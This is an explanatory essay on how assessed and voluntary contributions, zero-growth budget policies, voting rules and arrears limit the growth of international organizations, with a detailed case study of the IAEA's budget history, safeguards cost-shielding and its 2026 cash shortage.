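# How funding formulas and decision rules limit the later growth of international organizations

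## How international organizations raise money and take decisions

An international organization is a body that states set up, usually by treaty, to do work that none of them can do well alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates responses to epidemics, and the United Nations (UN) runs peacekeeping missions, among other things. Each has a founding text that states its tasks, a governing body in which member states make decisions, and a secretariat, the permanent staff who carry out those decisions. None of the three can levy taxes, so they depend on what their members agree to pay and actually pay. Over the decades, demand for their work has often grown faster than that income. Anyone who drafts a charter for a new body, including the international bodies for artificial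 intelligence now under discussion, has to decide how its income and decision-making will keep up with work that nobody can foresee.

### Where the money comes from

The oldest source of funding is the assessed contribution, dues that each member state is legally bound to pay in an amount set by a formula. Assessed contributions fund the regular budget, the part of an organization's spending that its governing body can plan with some confidence. The UN also assesses its members separately for peacekeeping.

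States, foundations and companies can also make voluntary contributions, which vary greatly in how useful they are to the organization. The glossary in the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Budgetary and financial situation of the organizations of the United Nations system* (2024) separates "core" contributions, for which the donor requires no specific use, from "non-core" contributions, whose use the donor specifies. Non-core contributions are commonly called earmarked money. Dues and core contributions together make up an organization's flexible money, which its governing body can direct to any part of the programme.

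Some organizations also sell services. The World Intellectual Property Organization earns most of its income from registration work, and the UN Office for Project Services, which manages projects for governments and other UN bodies, earns all of its income from its clients. Fees rise with demand, and members do not have to negotiate them every year, but they depend on customers, and a state under inspection is unlikely to be a willing customer.

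The UN system has come to rely less on assessed contributions and more on earmarked money. *Budgeting in organizations of the United Nations system* (Chernikov, al-Musawi and Seyoum, 2024), a review for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, reports that the system's yearly revenue rose from $39.6 billion in 2011 to $67.6 billion in 2023. Assessed contributions rose only from $13.3 billion to $13.8 billion, less than 4% in twelve years, which even mild inflation would have cancelled. Their share of the total fell from about a third to a fifth. Earmarked money more than doubled, from $19.7 billion to $41.0 billion, and supplied about three quarters of the total growth.

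The constraints on the UN system therefore do not show in its total revenue. The chair of one budget committee told Chernikov and colleagues that the growth of voluntary funding was a "double-edged sword": it draws donors into the work, but it can split an organization's aims among the purposes that donors prefer. Voluntary funding can also stop at short notice. Tamonan (2026) calculated in *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* that the system's income, at constant prices, had already slipped from $69.6 billion in 2023 to $68.3 billion in 2024. In 2025, the United States and European donors cut back, and some UN organizations faced reductions of up to 50%, according to MOPAN, a network of states that evaluates the multilateral bodies they fund.

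### How a scale of assessments works

A scale of assessments lists each member's percentage share of the assessed total. The UN's scale, which the General Assembly sets every three years, is based on capacity to pay. The calculation starts with each country's national income, averaged over several years, and makes an allowance for foreign debt. Countries whose income per head is below the world average then get a discount. For 2025–2027 the discount is 80% of the gap, so a country whose income per head is 50% below the average has 40% of its income excluded from the calculation. Finally, the Assembly applies limits so that no member pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%, and no country on the UN's list of least developed countries pays more than 0.01%.

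Suppose an organization has three members, a budget of 100 million and a rule that no member pays more than 50% of it. The members' average income per head is 20,000. Member C's is 7,500, which is 62.5% below the average. The formula discounts C's income by 80% of that gap, so it excludes half of C's income when calculating its share.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 10 | 10 | 40 |
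| National income (billions) | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Income per head | 60,000 | 30,000 | 7,500 |
| Income that counts (billions) | 600 | 300 | 150 |
| Share before the cap | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Share after the cap | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Dues (millions) | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

On income alone, C would have paid 25%. The discount moves part of that share to A and B, and the cap then moves some of A's share back to B and C. Members' shares differ far more at the UN. On a budget the size of the UN's in 2023 (about $3.4 billion), a 22% share is roughly $747 million and a 0.001% share is about $34,000, before various credits. The United States is the only member at the 22% cap.

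Other organizations measure capacity differently. WHO's *Assessed contributions* describes a scale that the UN calculates and WHO adjusts for its own membership. The International Civil Aviation Organization gives a quarter of the weight to a country's importance in aviation. At the International Maritime Organization, merchant tonnage determines 87.5% of what remains after a minimum payment, so a small country with a large shipping register can owe a lot. Members of the International Telecommunication Union choose their own class of contribution.

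All these formulas except the last divide a total that the members set separately. If the incomes of A, B and C all doubled, their shares would not change, and their dues would rise only if the members voted for a larger budget. A scale tied to national income therefore does not guarantee that revenue will grow with the world economy, because growth in the total depends on budget policy.

### Two ways of not growing

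For long periods the large contributors have pressed for one of two policies on the total budget. Under zero real growth, the budget rises only with inflation. Under zero nominal growth, it stays at the same sum of money, so inflation reduces what it can buy. Over a couple of decades, the difference between the two policies becomes very large.

If inflation is 3% a year, a fixed budget of 100 million will buy after 20 years what about 55 million (100 ÷ 1.03^20) bought at the start. If the workload also grows by 3% a year, because more states join or there are more sites to inspect, the work will by then cost about 181 million in starting prices.

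| Year | Zero nominal growth buys | Zero real growth buys | The work costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 74 | 100 | 134 |
| 20 | 55 | 100 | 181 |

*Millions, in the prices of year 0.*

In year 20, the organization can pay for 55% of its work under zero real growth and 31% under zero nominal growth. Each budget round reduces the organization's purchasing power by only about 3%, which a finance minister can plausibly call an efficiency saving. Some of it may well be one, and the calculation leaves out any productivity gains. But to close the gap, staff would have to get 3% more done with the same resources every year for 20 years under zero real growth, and about 6% more under zero nominal growth.

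Some budgets are frozen at the same sum for years. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination lists the regular budget of the Food and Agriculture Organization as $500,317,500 in every year from 2018 to 2023. When the parties to the UN climate convention asked their secretariat for a zero nominal growth option for 2018–2019, the staff drew one up at the existing total of €54,648,484. UNFCCC's *Zero nominal growth scenario* (2017) estimated that absorbing higher staff costs alone would amount to a 3% cut.

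Zero real growth protects a budget only to the extent that members compensate for rising costs. According to WHO's *Proposed budget 2000-2001* (1999), the secretariat takes the last approved budget as its baseline, adds expected inflation at headquarters and in six regions, and adjusts for exchange rates. The result becomes the baseline for the next round, so any shortfall carries over into all later rounds. WHO's approved two-year budget rose from $609 million in 1988–1989 to $843 million in 1998–1999, but it lost 21% of its purchasing power over those twelve years, measured against the secretariat's own estimates of what full compensation would have required. A secretariat has an interest in a high figure, but the fall in regular-budget posts in established offices, from 2,889 to 2,617 over roughly the same period, is harder to dispute.

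### Who can block a decision

In most UN organizations, a body made up of all members approves the budget. Its decision rule determines how much opposition is needed to block an increase.

Under a simple majority, a proposal needs more than half of the votes, so opponents need at least half to defeat it. A qualified majority sets a higher threshold. The UN General Assembly decides budget questions by two-thirds of members present and voting, with one vote for each country, as the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026) explains. If all 193 members vote, 129 must be in favour, and 65 can block. Under consensus, a proposal passes only if no member objects.

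Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, commonly in proportion to what they pay in. A member's power to block a decision then depends on its share of the votes as much as on the threshold. If A, B and C cast votes in proportion to their dues and an increase needs 85% of the votes, any member with more than 15% can block it. All three can do so, since even C holds 16.7%. In a larger organization with the same threshold, a state with 2% of the votes can block an increase only by joining with others to pass 15%.

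Equal votes create the opposite problem. If each member has one vote and a budget needs a two-thirds majority, B and C can pass a budget of which A must pay half. The same can happen at the UN. Forty of the least developed countries together have forty votes and pay at most 0.4% of the regular budget, while the United States has one vote and pays up to 22%. Large contributors object that countries can approve spending that others will pay for. Poorer members answer that the formula already reflects what each country can afford, and that a state's influence should not depend on its wealth.

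The General Assembly seldom uses its two-thirds rule. It adopts most budget decisions by consensus, a habit that took hold after a bargain with the large contributors in 1986. The written rule still matters because members know that a vote is possible, and an isolated objector may give way rather than lose one. Consensus probably survives where no text requires it because a majority that outvotes a large contributor still needs that contributor's money. But seeking consensus can leave proposals undecided for years. For example, the IAEA relied on voluntary money when it set up a nuclear security fund in 2002, and the view that predictable assessed funding should eventually follow has never won consensus, according to Mayhew and Kirsten in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*.

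### Where a ceiling can sit

Here, a ceiling is any rule or settled practice that stops an organization's income or tasks from growing when demand for its work grows. A ceiling can occur in three places, which differ in who put it there and what it takes to remove it.

One source of limits is the founding treaty, which might fix dues as a sum of money, require every member's agreement to an increase, or list the permitted tasks so narrowly that new work needs an amendment. These limits are the hardest to lift because many members usually have to ratify an amendment. It is also easy to check whether a treaty contains them. The UN Charter, for example, does not cap any member's share of the budget. The 22% cap comes from a General Assembly resolution, and the Assembly could change it the next time it sets the scale of assessments.

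Ceilings can also come from later policy. Zero growth is the main example, and the large contributors have coordinated their positions on budgets since 1964 in what they call the Geneva Group. Such a policy may have very little formal standing. At the General Assembly's 1981 session, Bangladesh's delegate complained that the Secretary-General had settled on a growth rate before anyone had considered the programmes, and that the rate seemed to have been chosen "without any legislative basis", according to the UN General Assembly record. He accepted the need for financial discipline but argued that the Assembly should first have worked out what the agreed programmes would cost and then derived the growth rate from that. Ending a policy with no legal basis requires no legal act, but the states that support it have to change their minds, which can take a long time.

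Members may also approve a budget and then fail to pay for it, and these unpaid dues, or arrears, limit the organization as surely as a smaller budget would. The UN began 2024 with $67 million in cash, down from $700 million a year earlier (InDepthNews, 2024). Its reserve for such shortfalls, the Working Capital Fund, holds less than a month of regular spending. The United Nations list of advances for 2025 puts Albania's 0.010% share of the fund at $25,000, which implies a total of $250 million. A large contributor can also use late payment as a bargaining tool. According to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026), the United States has indicated that it will pay a significant portion of its 2026 dues if the Secretary-General carries out nine "quick win" reforms, a condition the membership did not vote to impose.

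Most penalties for late payment are mild. An IAEA member more than two years behind can lose its vote, so a state can run late for a long time without penalty. The International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union charge interest, and Chernikov and colleagues link this to collection rates so high that neither body keeps a working capital fund. The evidence is suggestive at best, because members of both bodies also choose how much to contribute, and a state that has chosen its own contribution has less reason to leave it unpaid.

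In each case, the timing of the organization's growth can show whether choices made at its founding or later choices limited it. If the treaty is the obstacle, growth should stall as soon as the organization's work exceeds what the treaty allows, and resume only after members amend the treaty or find a way around it. If the organization grew for decades under its original treaty and then stopped while the treaty stayed the same, the cause must be something its members did after the founding. The IAEA's statute dates from the 1950s and its members began to press for zero real growth in the 1980s, so it allows a fairly clean comparison of the periods before and after that pressure began.

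## The IAEA's regular budget since 1957

The IAEA began work in 1957 under a founding treaty, its Statute, that sets no upper limit on its budget. Members can increase the budget by a two-thirds vote, and after 1970 they did so fairly regularly. From the mid-1980s, under the same rules, they held its growth close to the rate of inflation, and in the 2020s they have let it fall behind inflation.

### What the Statute requires

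Articles V, VI and XIV of the Statute divide budget decisions between two bodies. The Director General, who heads the secretariat, sends a draft to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board then submits estimates to the General Conference, where every member state has one vote. The Conference can approve the budget or return it to the Board with recommendations, but it cannot write its own. Both bodies must approve the amount by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting.

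If all 35 governors vote, a budget needs 24 votes to pass the Board, and 12 can block it. In the Conference, which had 166 members in October 2015, the corresponding figures were 111 and 56. A state's dues do not affect its vote, so the United States, which pays about a quarter of the regular budget, has no veto. Large contributors acting together need the same 12 votes to block an increase on the Board.

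In practice, members seldom put the budget to a vote. They negotiate until nobody objects. Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, describes the routine in *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (Findlay, 2016), a study of the agency's finances. Late in the year before a budget is due for adoption, the secretariat reconciles its departments' bids and asks members informally how much of an increase they would accept. Delegations can go through the draft line by line. The secretariat also meets blocs of states, including the large contributors and the Non-Aligned Movement, which consists mostly of developing countries. A committee of the Board takes up the draft in May, and negotiations usually last until July, two months before the Conference meets.

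This habit lets a few determined delegations, far fewer than the 12 governors needed to block a vote, delay an agreement for months. Delay probably does more harm to states that want the agency's services than to states that want to save money. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), for example, the EU's governments warned that the draft budget for 2027 continued a series of real cuts that "will not be sustainable over time", but accepted it "in the spirit of consensus".

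Members have tried to change one budget rule in the Statute, the requirement for a new budget every year. Most UN organizations budget for two years at a time. In 1999 the Conference adopted an amendment to allow two-year budgets, which takes effect once two-thirds of the members ratify it. By 2015 only 57 of the required 108 had done so. Findlay blames inertia, since few states oppose the change. Even Australia, which usually favours reform, did not ratify it until 2014. Since the 1999–2000 budget, the secretariat has nonetheless drafted budgets for two years at a time, nominally divided into single years, and members adopt an "update" for the second year. Delegations therefore have an extra round of argument because of the annual rule, but it has probably had little effect on how much money the agency receives.

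### From growth to zero real growth

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, gave the agency far more to do. Every party without nuclear weapons must conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept its safeguards, which consist of inspections and accounting checks. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, members raised the budget in real terms "with some regularity" to pay for this work, and by the late 1970s safeguards had become the agency's largest programme. Members also agreed in 1971 to spare developing countries part of the cost, which must have made the growth easier for those countries to accept.

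By then the Geneva Group of large contributors already existed. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) write in an opinion column, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, that the group set out to restrain costs while the membership of UN organizations was expanding quickly. In the 1980s the group began to press for zero real growth throughout the UN system. Findlay finds that the IAEA has been under this policy in most years since 1985.

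By 2016 the group had 17 members, each of which paid more than 1% of UN budgets. The United Kingdom and the United States chair it permanently. Most of the others are Western states or their allies, but Russia and Mexico also belong. At the IAEA the members make separate but coordinated statements, and they sometimes lobby the secretariat or other members together. Argentina and Brazil, which are not in the group, often take an equally hard line on the budget, so the division is not simply between rich and poor states.

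A shared policy of the contributors explains the slower budget growth better than anything particular to nuclear inspection, since organizations with quite different tasks came under the same restriction at about the same time. Growth may also have slowed partly because the NPT had brought a single large increase in work, which was over by the 1980s, but the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards kept rising.

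The way the secretariat builds a budget has helped keep the policy in place. It starts from the existing budget and adds a price adjustment meant to cover inflation. Any real growth goes into the first year of the two-year cycle, and the second year normally gets only a price adjustment. An increase for inflation therefore needs little defence, while a larger one needs the support of the whole membership. The way governments fund their contributions makes that support harder to get. In some capitals the money comes from the foreign ministry, in others from the energy department, and sometimes several ministries with competing priorities pay for different parts of the agency's work.

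Even within the Geneva Group, governments have disagreed about what counts as real growth. Under most administrations, the United States has suggested that the term should cover only spending beyond what the agency needs for its statutory obligations, above all safeguards. Under that definition, the budget could have grown to cover new inspection duties without breaking the policy. Canada, supported by Japan and others, insisted that increases should cover only inflation. This stricter definition has mostly prevailed, although the United States is the agency's largest contributor.

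The United States has also given the IAEA better terms than other UN bodies. In legislation passed in 1999, Congress reduced the US share of UN organizations' budgets to 22% and called for zero nominal growth at the UN. It exempted the IAEA from both measures, and the US share of the agency's budget stayed above 25%.

### The budget disputes of 2003–2013

Support from George W. Bush's administration was decisive in 2003, when members approved a one-off increase of 10% in the regular budget. The increase was phased in over 2004–2007, which comes to about 2.4% a year.

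In 2007 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, asked for a much larger increase of 22% for the 2008–2009 budget. The Board would not approve even 4.6% for 2008. ElBaradei warned that the agency's "safeguards function" was being "eroded over time", but members settled on an average price adjustment of 2.8%. In 2009 he requested 11% in his last budget before retirement. Ten member states, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, sent a letter of protest. The new Obama administration did not sign it and was willing to go above 5%. After long negotiations under a Romanian ambassador, the Board approved real growth of 2.7% and a price adjustment of 2.7%.

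Even if all ten signatories had held seats on the Board, they would have been two votes short of blocking the budget, yet they got most of what they wanted. The habit of consensus is not the only likely reason. Other governments may have shared their doubts without signing, and states that outvote large contributors risk that those contributors will not pay. Still, the episode shows that an organized minority can substantially change the outcome without enough votes to defeat a proposal.

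ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, took office in December 2009 and repeated the request for an 11% increase. The global financial crisis was straining national budgets at the time, and Findlay calls the proposal "tone deaf". Some Western governors came into conflict with the Finnish diplomat whom the Board's chair had appointed to lead the talks. Amano asked for less in later years, but members still reduced his figures.

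| Year of negotiation | First budget year | Increase requested | Increase approved for the first year | Real growth included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2008 | 22% (over 2008–2009) | 2.8% | None |
| 2009 | 2010 | 11% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| 2010 | 2011 | 11% | 3% | About 2% |
| 2011 | 2012 | Just over 5% | 2.1% | About 1% |

*Figures from Findlay; the last column for 2010 and 2011 subtracts the price adjustment.*

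The 2012 budget was about 6% larger in real terms than the 2009 budget. Zero real growth has never completely prevented increases, but each increase between 2009 and 2012 took months of bargaining, and none came close to what the secretariat had said it needed.

In 2013, for the only time, the United States took a harder position than its partners in the Geneva Group and refused an increase even for inflation. The reason was domestic, since a budget law of August 2011 had imposed automatic cuts on US federal spending, known as sequestration. The US government reviewed its position only in July 2013 and then accepted a modest increase for inflation. The Board's chair, John Barrett of Canada, could then turn to the Geneva Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, and they finished the negotiations in early August, a month before the Conference.

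The secretariat learned from these disputes to ask for less. Amano requested a 1.7% increase for 2016 and received 1.5%. His successor, Rafael Grossi, proposed zero real growth from the outset for both 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. The gap between requests and approvals had nearly closed, but this may only be because the secretariat had stopped asking for more, so the small gap is not evidence that the agency had enough money.

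Then inflation rose, and members let the budget fall in real terms. In 2022 the secretariat calculated that it would need 11.6% more money in 2023 to do the same work as before. A special session of the General Conference approved 6.6%. According to Mayhew and Kirsten's figures, the budget rose from €390.2 million to €415.9 million, about €19.5 million less than the secretariat had calculated it would need. By the secretariat's estimate of its costs, this was a real cut of roughly 4.5% in one year, and it wiped out most of the real growth that members had approved for 2010–2012. Consecutive budgets in the mid-2020s have had no nominal growth at all, so the agency's purchasing power now falls every year.

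### More to inspect, but few more inspectors

The number of facilities under safeguards more than tripled over 25 years, according to an estimate by the US National Nuclear Security Administration that Findlay cites. The stock of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the materials most useful for weapons, increased sixfold. Yet the agency had about 250 inspectors in 2016, and that number had not changed for several years.

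The comparison is imprecise because the two figures cover different periods and the number of inspectors is only a rough measure of capacity. Cameras and other remote monitoring devices now do some of the work that once required a visit, and the agency has hired more analysts to study satellite images and published sources. Budget limits and better technology both encouraged this shift. Tripling the number of inspectors to match the growth in facilities would probably have wasted money.

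Carlson and Tilemann now put the number at "some 800 highly trained IAEA inspectors", who carry out almost 3,000 verification activities in the field each year. This figure probably also includes analysts, technicians and other safeguards staff, or everyone authorized to take part in an inspection. Otherwise, the inspectorate would have more than tripled in a decade, while the safeguards budget rose only from €135.0 million in 2016 to €163.8 million in 2023, before adjusting for inflation. The agency does not regularly publish the number of its inspectors. It prefers to count person-days of inspection, partly because staff numbers change constantly.

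Other measures of demand have kept rising. The IAEA had 166 members in 2015 and has more than 180 now. Most of the states that joined in the years before 2015 were small and poor, so they added little to its income but wanted its help. In 1997, the first state adopted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access than ordinary safeguards do. By 2015, 127 states had one in force. In its statement on the 2027 budget, the EU said that the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards were still growing and would probably require more funding.

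Crises add costs that budget formulas do not account for. The agency's work in Iran cost €3.1 million in 2009 and €12.5 million in 2014, more than in any other country except Japan. In August 2015, Amano told the Board that monitoring an interim agreement with Iran required €800,000 a month and that voluntary contributions for it would run out by the end of September. Monitoring the full nuclear agreement, which Iran and six powers had concluded a month earlier, would cost an estimated €9.2 million a year. The agency's entire regular budget rose by about €5 million for 2016. Amano proposed no change to members' dues for that year and relied on interested governments to pay.

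The agency's plans list activities that members have approved but that the regular budget does not cover. By Mayhew and Kirsten's figures, the cost of these activities rose from €87.6 million in 2018 to €149.5 million in 2023, or by 71%, while the regular budget grew by 15%. The secretariat draws up the list and has some incentive to make it long, but the agency cannot carry out this work without voluntary contributions.

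The agency stopped all its field work in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict there, and by 8 June it had since made one routine inspection, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant (IAEA, 2026). A larger budget would not have opened the other sites. But in his 8 June statement to the Board, Grossi said that everyone expects the agency to verify any diplomatic settlement, and budgets that shrink in real terms leave it little room to take on such a task at short notice.

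### The case for a tight budget

Defenders of zero real growth say it imposes discipline. They argue that an organization that has no competitors and does not answer directly to taxpayers can easily let its costs rise, and that a fixed budget forces it to drop less important work. Findlay criticizes the policy but accepts much of this argument. He writes that the policy kept the agency fairly compact and made it set priorities and look continually for savings, and that the agency is by all accounts among the most effective and efficient in the UN system. The share of the regular budget spent on policy and administration has fallen for years, largely because of efficiency gains. Mayhew and Kirsten's figures show a further small decline, from 22.5% in 2014 to 21.6% in 2023.

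Contributors also had reason to distrust some of the secretariat's requests. Findlay faults it for giving little evidence for its proposals and not explaining how it had prepared them. It had promised large savings from "integrated safeguards", under which the agency inspects a state less intensively once it has concluded that the state has kept its commitments. The external auditor found that the secretariat could not demonstrate these savings "in hard figures", so finance ministries had fair grounds to refuse its request for 11% more. Canada and its allies wanted the agency to deal with such weaknesses before they would consider real growth.

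None of this shows that zero real growth is the right limit. A tight budget encourages an organization to save, but a uniform rule restricts new work assigned by members as well as wasteful spending. Carlson and Tilemann call zero-growth policies "blunt instruments" and argue that contributors should judge each agency's needs separately. The looser American interpretation of real growth would have partly met this aim, because it exempted work the agency is legally required to do.

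The policy's costs also take a long time to appear. An agency short of money can still send out inspectors this year if it puts off repairs and replacements. After a decade or two, its laboratories and equipment are out of date and it has to replace much of them at once. By 2016, Findlay reports, the IAEA was making a major effort to repair "years of neglect" in its safeguards infrastructure. It also had to renovate its nuclear applications laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. It needed €7 million to replace 200 to 250 old surveillance cameras in 2016–2017 but had no funding for them. The regular budget for capital spending, which would ordinarily cover such purchases, was only €8 million in 2016.

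A study sponsored by the US Department of Energy in 2010 projected the cost of safeguards up to 2030 and concluded that the safeguards department's responsibilities would "quickly outstrip its resources" unless the regular budget rose significantly. The warning carries some weight because it came from within the US government, which co-chairs the Geneva Group. But the study may have overstated the growth in demand, because it relied on nuclear power forecasts made before the 2011 Fukushima accident, after which several countries reconsidered their plans.

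The contributors saved very little. Toomey and colleagues, at a US national laboratory, estimated in 2012 that the IAEA cost about as much per year as one F-22 fighter jet. In 2016, an extra 1% of real growth would have cost members about €3.6 million in total, including about €0.9 million from the United States. Large contributors might reply that dozens of organizations make similar requests, and that an exception for one would encourage the others to ask for the same. This is the most persuasive reason for a uniform rule, though it applies more to the rest of the UN system than to the IAEA.

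The published criticism comes from a fairly small circle. Findlay thanks Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, for commenting on his draft, and a former head of the IAEA's management department for much more extensive comments. The critics' factual claims about cameras and laboratories are specific enough to check, but nobody has measured how much better safeguards would have been with a larger budget.

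### The cash crisis of 2026

Until recently, members argued mainly about how large a budget to approve, but in 2025 late payment became the more urgent problem. At the end of 2021, members owed €81.2 million to the regular budget. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, on the agency's accounts for 2025, puts unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's assessment, and calls the increase unprecedented. The agency had spent 99.8% of its regular budget for the year, so it had hardly any unspent money to cover the shortfall.

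Grossi told the Board in November 2025 that late payments had caused a serious cash shortage, according to the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). All EU members had paid in full by then. In June 2026 he warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The EU's reply, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), noted that more than half of the members had not yet paid for the year, among them the largest contributors. The secretariat had already looked for savings, including in staff benefits, to cope with a budget frozen in nominal terms.

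The United States and China, the two largest contributors, together owe 45% of the regular budget. Carlson and Tilemann write that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. If the agency spent its budget evenly over the year and received every contribution except those two, it would run out of money around 20 July.

Carlson and Tilemann believe that the loss of voting rights after two years, the Statute's only penalty, has prevented prolonged default but does nothing to stop a large contributor from paying many months late every year. They describe the delays as "bullying behaviour" that could give the two states undue influence over the agency's priorities. They do not show that either state has demanded anything in return for its money, so the charge of bullying goes further than their evidence. Whatever the motive, late payment disrupts planning because the agency has to postpone or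 cancel work.

The late US payments are harder to explain as hostility to the IAEA. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut US assessed contributions to international organizations by 79%, but it keeps the IAEA among seven bodies that the administration says directly serve US interests, according to *proposed cuts to diplomacy and international assistance out of step*, a critique by USGLC, a coalition that campaigns for US spending abroad. That status may not protect the agency's US funding. In October 2026, Stricker (2026) wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that two leading nonproliferation agencies that the State Department had described in the same way were facing limits on their US funding. The IAEA is very probably one of the two.

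For the longer term, the secretariat has proposed enlarging the agency's cash reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or roughly €36 million under the budget it proposed for 2024 and 2025. In the calculation above, a reserve of that size would keep the agency running for one more month, until about 20 August. It would help with ordinary payment delays, but not if the United States and China both paid in the last months of the year.

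The EU supports the proposal and hopes members can agree on the details by consensus in 2027. Consensus may be hard to reach. The General Conference of September 2026 adopted none of its five traditional resolutions, according to RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), which cites Russia's mission in Vienna.

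## The IAEA's side bargains over safeguards, aid and donor money

The members that held down the IAEA's regular budget still wanted inspections, aid for civilian nuclear projects and working laboratories. They paid for much of this through special arrangements: a discount on safeguards for poorer members, a separate fund for aid, and voluntary contributions from governments to programmes they favoured. These arrangements kept the agency running but gave several groups of states a reason to resist a larger regular budget.

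### The discount on safeguards

As safeguards grew after 1970, developing countries complained that they were paying to inspect an industry that mostly belonged to rich ones. In 1971 the Board agreed to "shield" them from part of the cost. Findlay explains in his 2016 study that a state qualified if its income per head was below one third of the average for the ten richest members. Most members qualified, and the richest states, which now number 32, made up the difference.

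In the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), the secretariat splits the budget into safeguards (about €172 million for 2026) and everything else (about €267 million). It then adjusts each member's share from the UN scale to get a "base rate". Because the United States pays a larger share than at the UN, most other members' base rates are about 4% lower than their UN shares. Every member pays its full base rate on the non-safeguards budget. For safeguards, a shielded state pays only a set percentage of its base rate, and the unshielded states divide the remaining cost in proportion to their base rates.

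Suppose safeguards cost 100 million and the shielded states' base rates add up to 20%. Country P is one of these states, with a base rate of 1%. Country R is unshielded and has a base rate of 10%. The table shows what they pay without shielding, with an illustrative 50% discount, and with the poorest group's 12% discount for 2026.

| Dues for safeguards (millions) | No discount | 50% discount | 12% discount |
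|---|---|---|---|
| Country P (shielded) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Other shielded states | 19.00 | 9.50 | 16.72 |
| Country R (unshielded) | 10.00 | 11.25 | 10.30 |
| Other unshielded states | 70.00 | 78.75 | 72.10 |
| Total | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The agency receives the same total in every case, so shielding did not limit its income directly, but it shifted part of the cost of growth from shielded states to the others. With a 50% discount, each additional million for safeguards costs R 112,500 instead of 100,000, and states like R already want a tight budget. P pays half as much for the increase as it otherwise would, so it has less reason to object. This was probably a good trade in the 1970s, because the agency needed poorer states to accept a large expansion of inspections that brought them few visible benefits.

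By the 1990s almost every state was under safeguards of some kind, and several shielded countries had become much richer. Shielded members saved about €6.1 million in 2015, with China saving nearly €1.8 million of that. The United States paid about €2 million extra. These sums were small for both governments, but China's discount was hard to defend because it had the world's second-largest economy and a fast-growing nuclear industry.

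The list of shielded states also adjusted poorly to changes in income. Greece lost its discount in 2012 because of its income in 2006, and it could not get the discount back after its economy collapsed. Saudi Arabia, which was richer per head than Greece, still had one in 2015. Poor countries that joined after the phase-out began received a discount only if they were on the UN's list of least developed countries, so Papua New Guinea never received one.

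Findlay dates the agreement to end shielding to 2006, but the IAEA traces it to a 2003 resolution of the 47th General Conference and says the phase-out began in 2006. Members divided the shielded states into four groups by income and raised their payments a little each year. The richest group reached its full rate in 2012, the next in 2019, and the third, which included China, in 2024. The poorest group pays 88% of its full rate for 2026. Safeguards make up 39% of total dues, so the remaining discount lowers a country's bill by less than 5%.

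Findlay expected the last discounts to end in 2030. But the 12- and 17-year transition periods for the second and third groups must have started in 2008, given when they ended. If the poorest group's 25 years also began then, its discount will last until 2032, and members will have taken almost three decades to remove a subsidy worth a few million euros a year.

### Why aid and inspections hold each other back

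The agency's technical cooperation projects help members use nuclear techniques in medicine, farming and other civilian fields. About 131 states received this aid in 2014. The Statute commits the agency to spreading the benefits of atomic energy, but it names only administration and safeguards as core functions for the regular budget. The regular budget therefore pays for managing the projects, and a separate Technical Cooperation Fund pays for the projects.

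By the early 1980s safeguards took almost half of the agency's budget, and developing countries wanted aid to keep pace. In 1981 they used their votes in the General Conference to call for aid to be moved into the regular budget or funded just as predictably. The large donors refused to put it in the regular budget. The Board instead gave every member a target share of the aid fund, based on the UN scale, but left payment voluntary. In 2013 these "assessed voluntary contributions" reached 92.7% of the fund's target, while the regular budget collected 92.8% of its compulsory dues.

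Donors say that development aid should be voluntary everywhere, and they also worry about how compulsory funding would affect the IAEA's budget talks. If aid and safeguards shared one budget, developing countries could refuse an increase for safeguards until aid rose by as much or more, or eventually demand equal amounts for both. To some extent they already do this. The Non-Aligned Movement argues that a larger safeguards budget should bring a larger aid fund, and because the IAEA usually adopts budgets by consensus, the movement's members can delay a budget while they press for this. Shea (2006), in *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT*, listed the need for some balance with technical cooperation among the obstacles to a larger safeguards budget. He added that the Director General had rejected members' suggestions to cut other programmes to pay for safeguards.

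This makes safeguards more expensive for donors than they look. Between 2006 and 2012, yearly spending on aid ranged from 50% to 69.5% of spending on safeguards. If the ratio stayed in that range, each extra euro for inspections would add 50 to 70 cents of aid, and the donors would pay most of both. A government that wants more inspections may therefore hesitate to ask for them. Developing countries face a similar problem, since donors that want to limit their total bill will resist committing to more aid.

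The ratio also shows that the link is fairly loose. Findlay writes that funding for the two had risen "roughly in lock-step" for at least a decade, but that is hard to reconcile with the ratio falling by nearly 20 percentage points in six years. Members seem to use the link as a bargaining position whenever either side wants more money.

The arrangement has probably made the aid programme worse. Donors complain that project proposals are thin and arrive too late for proper review, and they doubt that recipients need every project. But the sums are small for them. In 2014, the United Kingdom gave the fund about £2.7 million out of an aid budget of nearly £11.8 billion. According to a leaked US diplomatic cable, the British ambassador told colleagues in Vienna that technical cooperation "was the price we pay for the IAEA we want". Donors who see aid this way have little reason to push for better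 projects, and recipients have little reason to invite closer scrutiny.

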